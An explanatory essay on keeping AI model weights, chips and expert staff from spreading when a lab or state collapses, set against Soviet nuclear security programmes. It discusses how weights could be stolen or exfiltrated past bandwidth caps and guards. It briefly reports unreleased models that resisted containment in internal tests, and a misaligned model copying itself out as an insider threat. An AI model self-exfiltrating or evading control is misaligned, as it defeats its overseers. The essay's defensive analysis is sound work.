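# Containing AI expertise and model weights when a state or lab collapses

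## What can spread when an AI lab or an AI-capable state fails

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the best current level. It has trained models, unpublished methods for making them, staff who can use those methods, and access to very large numbers of specialised chips. While the lab is operating normally, keeping others from getting these is fairly ordinary security work. Containment is different after a failure because the company may have no money, or the country no working government, and somebody still has to stop the models and know-how from reaching states or groups that did not have them. Specialists call that spread proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons.

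The closest precedent is the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left warheads, enriched uranium and weapons scientists to governments that could barely pay for them. The United States responded with Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme to help those governments secure and destroy the weapons. AI has no case on that scale, but it has smaller ones, including a company that a war split in two and labs that lost much of their senior staff. How far the nuclear experience applies to AI depends on what gets out, and several quite different things can get out of an AI lab.

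### The file, the chips and the people

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. Training starts with roughly random values and adjusts them over weeks or months, using huge amounts of text and other data, until the model's output is good. The file containing the finished numbers is called the model weights.

RAND, an American research organisation, focused its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* on the weights file largely because of cost. Whoever obtains the file avoids paying for training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training newer models costs more. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) put the cost of frontier training runs at close to $1 billion.

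Compute means the chips that train and run models, together with the data centres that house them. Training a model takes far more compute than running a single copy. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 2 terabytes of weights. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the last few years, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can just hold the weights, and a usable setup needs somewhat more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

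An algorithmic insight is an unpublished method or finding, such as a way of cleaning data or a change to the model's internal layout, that makes training or running a model better or cheaper. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge these insights harder to protect than weights, partly because some fit into a few sentences. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has kept several large training runs going through hardware faults and instabilities has knowledge useful for the next run that no document contains. Often this knowledge is spread across a team, and no single engineer has all of it.

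Someone who has a model's weights but no chips can't run the model, but can wait, sell the file or publish it. The wait need not be long, since a few dozen chips are enough and plenty exist outside the leading labs. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that a lot of the world's AI compute was not being used by the top labs. The holder also needs the model's architecture, the layout that the weights fit into, but RAND thought a thief might infer that from the weights themselves.

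Anyone who has both the weights and the chips to run them can use the model at once, even without an expert team. They can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it cheaply for other purposes. Building a successor is harder without experts, so the stolen model becomes outdated. This limit may not last. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes as its main case a lab close to fully automating its own research. A thief who stole that kind of model would have a system able to do part of the research team's work.

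Chips without weights or a team are the least alarming combination. Their owner can rent them out or use them to run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights). A team without weights or chips would take longer to pose a risk but is perhaps more serious in the long run. It would need a backer with money, data and compute, and then months or years of work, but it could then produce a model and go on to build a better one.

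### Twenty-seven minutes or half a year

The time needed to copy out the 2-terabyte file depends on the network link. The file is 16 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, would transfer it in about 27 minutes. A link capped at 1 megabit a second would take about 185 days.

Labs have begun to use this arithmetic for defence. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced preliminary limits on the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The limits were meant to slow a theft enough for staff to notice it before it finished. Thiergart and colleagues want such limits built into hardware, so that they hold even if nobody notices the theft.

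RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different models in mind. A cap of one megabit a second allows roughly 20,000 English words a second. That could be enough for a closed research cluster, but it is far too little for a product like OpenAI's, with around a billion users. A low cap therefore suits models that a lab uses only internally much better than models it sells.

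Uranium is easier to guard than model weights. It is scarce, and making the weapons-grade kind takes large, conspicuous plants. Inspectors can detect a theft by weighing the stock and comparing the result with the records, and police who recover the stolen uranium have undone the theft. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory check won't reveal it, and recovering one copy proves nothing about the others. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared a theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison exaggerates what the models of 2024 could do, but it is right that a thief can take an exact duplicate. RAND already counted at least one leading model, arguably two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly.

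Model weights are in one respect easier to contain than enriched uranium, because uranium stays usable while a model loses its advantage as others catch up. Open-weight models ran about four months behind the closed frontier in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If that gap holds, a thief who needs 185 days to copy out the weights of a newly released model will end up with nothing better than what anyone can download for free by then. Containment may therefore only have to work for months, whereas nuclear custody has to work for generations. The argument is weaker for models that labs have not released, because nobody outside the labs knows how far ahead those models are.

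### Who holds the strongest models in late 2026

Epoch AI tracks five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The list is not exhaustive and includes no Chinese companies. Epoch's median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025 range from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI to 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with wide error bars, especially for Google and Meta.

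These companies have better models than the ones they sell. In 2025 it was already normal for them to release a model some months after finishing it, and the delay has since grown. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

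There is little doubt that such models exist, although the accounts come from unnamed sources. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A lab that failed could lose models stronger than anything on the market, with safeguards that its own staff consider unfinished. An outsider sent to secure the site, such as a court officer, might not know that these models existed. The models may also be a hazard themselves. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, though their draft does not yet contain measures specific to it.

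### Four kinds of failure

"Collapse" covers at least four situations, which differ in who still guards the data centre and who pays the guards.

**The state breaks down.** The company may still be solvent, but it loses the protection of police and courts, and perhaps a working currency and electricity supply. The data centre's owner can pay the guards only as long as the banks function, and any armed group nearby can overpower them. RAND includes "armed break-in" and "military takeover" in its list of 38 ways to get at weights. The usual remedy is a response force, which Thiergart and colleagues want to arrive within five to fifteen minutes of an alarm, depending on how the material is stored. A broken state may have none to send. If a lab rents servers abroad, its headquarters may be in the failed state while its weights are safe in another country, or the reverse.

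**The company becomes insolvent.** Police and courts still work, and physical security at the data centers may be unaffected. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which employ the guards and go on paying them. As the lab's unpaid bills accumulate, though, these providers start to want the chips back for customers who can pay. The weak spot is the lab's own security team, which watches the logs and controls the keys, because the lab pays their wages. Bankruptcy law then determines who may sell the weights. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are less exposed because they use their parent companies' chips and would run out of money only if the parent cut them off or failed itself.

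If a lab's staff leave together, they take its insights and tacit knowledge with them. The servers keep running, the guards and landlord stay, and revenue may keep coming in for a while. In principle the weights also stay behind if they were only ever in the data centre, but they may not have been. In *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published some time after RAND's report, the speaker remarked that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops.

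**A government or a rival seizes the organisation.** Staff still get paid, and the guards take orders from the new owner. The security system may work perfectly but protect the weights for the people the old management wanted to keep out. In its analysis of state attackers, RAND mostly assumes a foreign service that steals in secret, but it warned that labs would have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

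These can follow from one another. A war may drive out the staff, cut off the revenue and end in a forced sale.

### What RAND's security levels take for granted

RAND sorted defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. The last column of the table is an inference from the measures and does not come from RAND.

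| Level | Should stop | Examples of measures | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login, a commercial cloud provider's data centre | The cloud contract |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Guarded data centres, qualified staff always available, money set aside for incidents | The payroll |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme | Managers who act on warnings, and enough loyal staff |
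| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, more guards, a security team that can resist other departments | A board that backs security over revenue |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, keys that nobody can recover once lost | Probably a national security service that helps |

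RAND wrote its study for labs that are operating normally and can carry out the protective measures themselves. The study does not cover planning for a model that has already escaped. In a collapse, the organisation responsible for these measures is itself in trouble and may be unable to carry them out.

Security for model weights assumes that the lab can pay for it. Guards and on-call engineers cost money every month, and a company short of cash can cut back on both without any customer noticing. Less obviously, security also assumes that the lab is still being managed. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to weights, and Thiergart and colleagues propose that at least one specially vetted custodian take part in any operation on them. If the custodians have resigned, either nobody can lawfully move or delete the weights, or someone facing a deadline relaxes the rule.

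Security also depends on staff loyalty. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND named them as one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. The insider programmes that begin at SL3 look for warning signs, and the American government guidance on which Thiergart and colleagues build mentions patterns of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with coworkers. Much of the staff at a lab that is about to stop paying people would fit this description. By then the threat of dismissal is also a weak deterrent, and an employer that no longer exists cannot enforce a non-disclosure agreement.

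Encryption and a hardware cap on outgoing data both keep working after the staff have left. But if no one is monitoring the network, a thief can take the 185 days needed to send the weights out under the cap, and a bankruptcy or a civil war can easily last longer than that. The cap also doesn't stop someone who can reach the machines, because 2 terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Since the cap makes physical theft the faster route, the building needs guards, much as a uranium store does.

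No lab was near the top of the scale, according to the most recent public information. AI Frontiers noted in August 2025 that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. Anthropic's 2025 protections mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The task force behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants labs to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

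Even then a lab would need outside help. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded from interviews and a workshop with experts that labs face state threats no single company can handle. They recommend that governments share intelligence and pay for measures with no commercial return. That support could keep a lab secure through an insolvency, but only if the government is able to provide it. In 1991 the Soviet successor states mostly were not, and the money and engineers for their warheads had to come from abroad.

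## Securing Soviet warheads and uranium

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, nobody could be sure who would control the Soviet nuclear arsenal a year later. That November, a bipartisan group of 15 US senators proposed spending up to $500 million to help the Soviets guard and dismantle 15,000 nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'*. Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, sponsored the amendment that created Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), also known as Nunn-Lugar. Academics and think tanks with foundation money had helped prepare it. The White House did little to support it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*.

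The Senate approved the amendment by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget on destroying weapons, moving and storing them safely before destruction, and safeguarding against their spread. The United States now had money and legal authority, but it did not yet have permission to enter any of the weapons sites.

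In June 1992 Russia and the United States signed what officials called the umbrella agreement. It exempted American aid from Russian taxes and customs duties, protected American contractors from liability for accidents, and gave American officials the right to check what became of the equipment. Within about two years, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all agreed to take part, according to NTI (2012), an American nonproliferation group.

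### Warheads in three new countries

A CIA list from September 1991 showed 3,429 strategic (long-range) warheads outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes the list along with Russian papers from the period. The three countries could not easily have used the warheads, because Moscow kept the launch codes. In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told the American secretary of state that Russia was also considering having its technicians disable the missiles by swapping a minor component during routine maintenance.

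The warheads were also aging. Vitaly Kataev, a manager in the Russian arms industry, wrote in 1994 that they had a permitted life of 12 years and that some of those in Ukraine were close to that limit. He advised against continuing to ask for them, because Ukraine would soon ask Russia to take them and would pay for it.

Ukraine held out for compensation and security assurances before giving up its warheads. It got Russian fuel for its nuclear power stations and, in December 1994, a memorandum in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left for Russia from Kazakhstan in April 1995, from Ukraine in June 1996 and from Belarus that November.

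In December 1991 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, pointed out that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, as many as 250 could go astray. As far as anyone knows, none did. Blanton and Savranskaya give Nunn-Lugar much of the credit, which seems a little generous, because Russia had pulled the tactical warheads, which were smaller and easiest for a thief to carry off, back onto its own territory by May 1992, a month before the umbrella agreement. CTR's contribution is clearer for the strategic weapons, because American money and diplomacy gave three governments a reason to give them up.

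### Project Sapphire

Uranium was a different problem because the new states did control the uranium on their territory. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan had made fuel for a Soviet submarine project that ended in 1981. The leftover fuel stayed in a warehouse, and Moscow apparently forgot about it, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

By 1993 the plant was close to bankruptcy and its workers had gone months without pay. Kazakhstan was about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open its facilities to inspectors. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) recounts how the country's leaders decided to offer the uranium informally to the United States. In September the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, met an American diplomat, Andy Weber, in the office of a company that sold hunting equipment. Mette mentioned uranium but not how much. In December an intermediary handed Weber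 a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos", enough for about 20 bombs. Washington asked for more details, then took no further action for a month.

By the end of January 1994, Jeffrey Starr of the Pentagon had assembled a team from several agencies. Members later described its arguments to the Manassas Journal Messenger for *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*. The team rejected the cheap option, improving security at the warehouse, because Kazakhstan's political future was uncertain. Some officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, but Russia showed no interest, and in June the Americans simply notified it of their plan.

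Weber and an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee had meanwhile inspected the stock. The building had an antique-looking padlock. The plant tracked the uranium by hand in record books, without radiation sensors or chemical tests, according to The Moscow Times' *How U.S. Tackled Uranium Transfer*. Defence secretary William Perry later insisted to reporters, in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994), that the Kazakhs had guarded it properly. They may well have had enough guards to stop a stranger, but more than 14,000 people worked at the site, and the record books would not have shown that one of them had taken some uranium.

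The two governments then had to agree on a price. American law allowed payment at market value, but Kazakhstan wanted more, so the Americans added about $20 million in aid, including patrol boats for the Caspian and a programme to find jobs for nuclear workers. Kazakhstan also asked that the price stay secret. *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (Laumulin, 1995) reports outside estimates of $15 million to $30 million for the whole deal. The airlift cost the Pentagon about $3 million more. Starr recalled that serious talks on the aid began only once the uranium was in Tennessee, which he took as a sign of Kazakhstan's trust.

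President Clinton approved the mission on 7 October 1994, and three C-5 transport planes brought in 31 people and their equipment. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, the stock weighed about 2,200 kilograms, of which some 600 were uranium-235, and was held in 1,032 containers of all shapes. Working 12 hours a day, six days a week, the technicians had repacked it into 448 standard drums by 11 November. They were also indiscreet, discussing classified matters in the hotel within earshot of foreigners and phoning home on the local network. Bad weather, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts then delayed the planes, and the last one left on 21 November.

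The operation took 14 months from Mette's first approach to the final flight. Packing took four weeks, and much of the rest was spent working out who would pay and which law covered the operation. "The U.S. government ought to be ashamed of itself," said Laura Holgate, who had worked on it at the Defense Department. The delay did no harm in the end, but it could have. The Americans found crates at the plant with Iranian addresses, and nobody ever confirmed what was in them.

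The Russian atomic energy ministry believed that Ulba held only 167 kilograms of a beryllium alloy and 27.5 kilograms of uranium dioxide, and that none of it could be used to make a bomb. According to Laumulin, the Americans flew out 558 kilograms of uranium-235. The records were badly wrong, but this hardly mattered because the team could weigh what was in the warehouse.

### Fences, seals and record books

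Most of the material was in Russia, which had inherited an estimated 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb requires as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 of the plutonium. Those figures come from *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by GAO, the office that checks federal spending for Congress. The Soviet system had protected this stock mainly by watching the workers and punishing offenders severely, with few of the alarms and measuring instruments that American sites used. This security weakened when the police state did. In July 1994 the US embassy in Moscow warned that staff at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had not been paid for three months, according to the National Security Archive (2014).

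In 1992 an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of its weapons-grade uranium. He took a few dozen grams at a time so that each loss would pass for ordinary production waste, and police caught him by accident. Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague in December 1994. Georgia seized about 100 grams from a Russian seller in a case that became public in 2007. None of these amounts comes near 25 kilograms, but larger thefts may have gone undetected.

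American and Russian weapons scientists were among the first to work on securing Soviet nuclear material. The directors of the main laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and within a few years American laboratory staff were helping their Russian colleagues install monitoring equipment. Both groups knew the work well enough to see where a dishonest colleague would start stealing. The scientists sometimes persuaded their governments to act. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the abandoned Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and saw trenches that scavengers had dug for scrap near plutonium left over from Soviet tests. Hecker (2023) recalls that his hosts were not certain they had a legal right to stop the scavengers. Kazakhstan owned the land, but only Russian scientists knew what was buried where, and Hecker worked to persuade the American, Russian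 and Kazakh governments to secure the plutonium together. The effort took 17 years, cost $150 million and is the subject of Harrell and Hoffman's *Plutonium Mountain*.

The Department of Energy upgraded security at ordinary sites in two phases. "Rapid" upgrades took 6 to 12 months and were deliberately simple. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and put seals on containers, and a new rule required two people to be present whenever anyone handled material. "Comprehensive" upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory.

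By the autumn of 2006, the US Department of Energy had spent about $1.3 billion and reported that 175 buildings, holding about 300 tonnes of nuclear material, were secure. GAO thought the number misleading because 51 of those buildings still had unfinished upgrades. The department considered theft by insiders the greatest danger, and most of the measures against it came in the second phase of upgrades. A further $920 million had gone to security at 62 warhead sites and for warheads in transit.

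GAO also doubted that the upgrades would last. The Americans finished work at one site in 1998, lost access from 1999 through 2002, and returned to find the equipment in severe disrepair. Repairs cost about $800,000. Russia had not agreed to follow-up visits at 44 permanent warhead stores. It kept the Americans out of its two warhead assembly plants, which probably held hundreds of tonnes of material, and refused even help that required no access. Congress wanted Russia to take over the full cost of the system by January 2013. Until then, the Department of Energy could give Russian guards helmets, radios and winter uniforms, but could not pay their wages.

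After ten years, the threat reduction programmes had taken roughly 6,000 warheads out of deployment and destroyed more than 400 missile silos and nearly 1,400 missiles, bombers and submarines, according to the Carnegie Endowment and RANSAC's *Reshaping U.S.–Russian Threat Reduction* (2002). They had also paid tens of thousands of weapons scientists to do peaceful research, but about half of Russia's weapons-grade material was still poorly protected. Under a separate purchase deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel, which for years supplied about a tenth of American electricity, according to Russia Matters. The last shipment left in November 2013.

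### Why Russia ended it

By then most of the cooperation was winding down. The agreement behind the Pentagon's work in Russia expired in June 2013 (Congressional Research Service, *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*), after Russia refused to renew it on the old terms. Russia could not afford to dismantle its own missiles in 1992, but twenty years later, after a long oil boom, it could, and its officials disliked being treated as a recipient of aid. They also objected to the liability clause, which left Russia to pay for accidents that American contractors caused.

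Russian suspicion of American help dated back to at least March 1992, when Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russian warheads to bring them under US control. A narrower agreement kept some work on nuclear materials going after 2013. Relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea, and at the end of 2014 Russia turned down further American help at most of its sites. Since then, outsiders have had little way to tell whether the security cameras still work.

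### Files and chips

Funding would be the easy part of using the same approach to secure a failed AI lab, at least if only the company had collapsed and not the American government. The first CTR budget of $400 million is less than half the cost of one frontier training run today.

Consent would be harder to get for model weights than it was for uranium. Kazakhstan wanted to be rid of its uranium because it had no use for it, had to pay to guard it and would soon have to explain it to inspectors. Model weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to store, so whoever ends up holding them has every reason to keep or sell them. The Budapest memorandum is also no longer a useful precedent. Russia broke it in 2014 and again in 2022, so a government asked to hand over its most powerful technology in return for promises will be less likely to trust them.

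The bigger obstacle is that files can be copied. If the Ulba warehouse had held drives containing a model's weights instead of uranium, Perry could not have told reporters that the weights were "forever out of the reach" of others, even after every drive had been flown out. Buying the weights would not have solved this, because a seller can hand over a file and still keep a copy, as Kazakhstan could not with its uranium. The seller may promise to delete the other copies, but the buyer has no good way to check. The lesson of Semipalatinsk still applies. The engineers who worked at the lab know where the copies were, so it would make sense to find and pay those engineers before doing anything else.

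Sapphire took 14 months, which would also be a problem for an operation to secure model weights. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading models, anyone could download an equally good model long before an operation that slow ended. Securing the weights would then be pointless, though that would be less serious than failing to stop a bomb.

Chips are much more like uranium. They are physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them, guards can watch them, and a team can remove them without leaving a copy behind. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms. Four such servers can run a model with 2 trillion parameters and would fit in a van, so even a small theft matters if the thief already has the weights. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, too many to steal unnoticed. Moving that many openly is also a large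 job. If OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 had consisted entirely of H100s, the servers would have weighed around 28,000 tonnes, or more than 200 full loads for a C-5.

AI chips differ from uranium in several ways. Factories keep making new chips, so a determined buyer can go elsewhere if one data centre is emptied. Chips also can't be made safe in the way that uranium can be diluted into reactor fuel, because a chip that can serve a hospital can serve a weapons programme just as well. On the other hand, chips become outdated within several years, while enriched uranium does not, and they have plenty of lawful buyers. If a lab went bankrupt in a working country, its cloud provider would take the chips back, and an airlift would be unnecessary. A data centre in a country that is falling apart is closer to Ulba. The choice would again be between improving security on site and flying the material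 out, and Starr's team had good reasons for not trusting security on site.

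## The science centres that paid former Soviet weapons scientists

The aid that Kazakhstan received for its uranium included a programme to find jobs for its nuclear workers. People like them lived all over the former Soviet Union, and their knowledge couldn't be airlifted out as the uranium was. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports estimates ranging from 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists at Soviet institutes in 1991. Western governments tried to keep these scientists from selling their expertise by paying them to do civilian research at home, an approach called scientist redirection.

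### A hundred dollars a month

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose 2004 lecture is the subject of the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* After touring the institutes, a committee of American experts estimated in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, often paid months late. Institutes usually spent the money from new contracts on wages they already owed.

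The Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, spent a quarter of its budget on salaries in 1991 and 65 percent in 1995. The share spent on research and equipment fell from at least 40 percent to 7 percent or less. The director thought the whole budget was worth about 5 percent of its 1991 value. If he was right, spending on salaries had fallen by almost nine tenths in real terms.

Weapons laboratories suffered too. The physicist Vladimir Nechai ran Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two centres for designing nuclear weapons. He killed himself in 1996, when his staff had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation", according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

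### Two years of negotiation

Germany first proposed an international fund for these scientists in 1991. In February 1992 the United States, Germany and Russia announced a plan for an International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed the agreement to establish it on 27 November.

The Russian parliament then had to ratify the agreement, and as many as five committees took part in the debate. Opponents argued that diplomatic status would give the centre's staff a licence to spy, and that the audit rules would let foreigners into secret sites. The government had answered many of these objections by October 1993, when President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in a larger political crisis. That December the four parties bypassed ratification by signing a protocol that put the agreement into force provisionally. The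 centre officially opened on 2 March 1994, fifteen months after the agreement was signed and about two years after the announcement.

By then most of the fall in funding that Ball described had already happened, and a foundation paid for by the financier George Soros had been handing out emergency grants. The ISTC also grew slowly. GAO counted 114 senior weapons scientists on projects with State Department money in 1994 and 333 in 1995. The number did not pass 5,000 until 1998. Other donors supported more people, but the centre did little during the worst two or three years.

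### From proposal to bank account

Scientists wrote a project proposal and submitted it through their institute to their own government, which had to approve it and certify that the senior members of the team had weapons expertise. The approval requirement gave Russia a veto, and four biological institutes under its defence ministry never submitted a proposal.

The centre's staff checked that the proposal contained a workplan and sent it on to the donors. Each donor chose which projects to fund, because the founders had decided against a common fund. The United States reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute's work with Iranians. Specialists from the American national laboratories and elsewhere judged the science. The officials normally recommended rejecting a proposal if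 fewer than half the team's members were former senior weapons scientists.

In a further review, reviewers checked proposals for military uses. They turned down a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once because it could equally have launched several warheads. They also had to consider whether a grant would sustain a weapons institute that might otherwise have cut back its research. American officials reviewed 148 proposals before a March 2001 meeting of the Moscow centre's board. They found that 92 met their criteria and funded 31.

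Once the board had approved a project, the centre's staff worked out a detailed agreement with the team. The scientists kept timesheets, and their institute sent in a financial report every quarter. After checking the report, the centre paid the money directly into each scientist's personal bank account. Senior scientists got $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, at a time when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The institute could receive at most 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads such as heating.

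Paying scientists directly was probably the best feature of the design. If the grants had gone through the institutes, a director months behind on wages would have been tempted to spread the money across the whole staff, including people with no weapons knowledge to sell. Directors could still narrow the pay gap a little by giving grant holders less of the institute's own money.

At least once during each project, technical specialists and accountants from the centre spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared the timesheets with the financial reports and looked at the results. Auditors from the US Defense Department carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, and took technical experts along on 44 of them. Most of the problems they found were minor. Officials in Kyiv said their most serious case was a scientist who had charged for days he spent in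 hospital, and he paid the money back.

The inspectors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, and they could look only at the funded project. In 2000 three quarters of the senior scientists on American projects worked on them for 100 days or less, and nearly half for 50 days or less. For the rest of the year they were free to do other research for their institutes, including work on Russian nuclear weapons. GAO concluded that the State Department knew little about what they did in that time.

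ISTC officials replied to such criticism that their aim had only ever been to make scientists less likely to sell their knowledge abroad, not to end weapons research in Russia. A part-time grant may have been enough for that. Fifty days at $21 a day came to about $1,050, roughly what an average Russian worker earned in a year, so a scientist who stood to lose the grant had a good reason to stay. But the centre could not find out whether he was also advising someone in Tehran by post.

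### Kyiv, and the search for permanent jobs

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States agreed on 25 October 1993 to set up a second centre, according to NTI's *Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU)*. The STCU, based in Kyiv, followed the same rules as the first centre and began funding projects in 1995. The European Union joined in 1998, after Sweden had become a member of the EU. By March 2001 the Kyiv centre had received $45 million for projects, against $283 million for the one in Moscow. It also relied much more on a single donor, the United States, which had supplied 72 percent of its project money, compared with 45 percent of the Moscow centre's.

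Between 1994 and 2012, the Moscow centre supported about 74,000 participants at more than 900 institutions, through some 2,760 projects that cost over $860 million (National Research Council, *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology*, 2013). That is about $11,600 per participant, including equipment and overheads. Redirecting the scientists was cheap because their ordinary pay had collapsed and few had a better legal offer. No donor could retain AI researchers for that little, since rival labs pay the best of them millions.

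Neither centre could support people indefinitely. In 1994 the US Department of Energy started a separate programme, later called Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which was supposed to move scientists into permanent private jobs. The department came to require every project to have an American company as a partner, which shared the cost and helped turn the research into something it could sell. The department sent much of the pay through the ISTC and STCU because they were exempt from local taxes. By April 2007 it reported that it had topped up the salaries of more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 lasting jobs.

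### The first assessment

A National Research Council committee assessed the ISTC in 1996, when the centre was two years old, after visiting 13 institutes and meeting about 100 scientists. One grant holder said that, unlike many institutions in Russia, "ISTC is not corrupt!" By March 1996 the centre's grants had reached about 12,500 people, covering half of a researcher's time on average. The committee concluded that the ISTC had achieved its main aim of giving weapons scientists other work, and it found no evidence that the money had supported military research.

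The National Research Council was less impressed by the commercial results. Many scientists assumed that someone ought to buy whatever product they had. Only 7 percent of ISTC grant holders had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the committee considered too few given the danger they posed. Grant holders also complained that the American collaborators named in their proposals made perhaps one short visit a year. The committee took this seriously because it believed scientists with friends in the West would be less open to other offers.

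Most of this evidence came from directors and scientists who received the grants and wanted them to continue. The committee also had no way of counting the sales of secrets that the grants had prevented. It warned that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's' could cause damage", referring to the physicist who gave the Manhattan Project's bomb design to the Soviet Union. But Fuchs spied out of conviction, so a research grant would not have stopped him.

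### Would they have gone to Iran?

Ball and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, tried to measure the effect of the grants by surveying more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been turned down, and 38 percent had never applied. Ball knew of no earlier study that had systematically compared scientists in the American programmes with those outside them.

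Twenty-one percent of the scientists surveyed said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among the rest. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while experience of weapons research made no difference. "The programs work," Ball told an audience. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) also called the programmes an overall success, but warned policymakers about the fifth of scientists who would consider moving.

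If half the sample held grants, 12 and 25 percent would average to about 18.5 percent, not 21. A likely explanation is that the researchers deliberately oversampled grant holders and then adjusted the overall figure. It would come to 21 percent if about three in ten scientists in the wider population had a Western grant.

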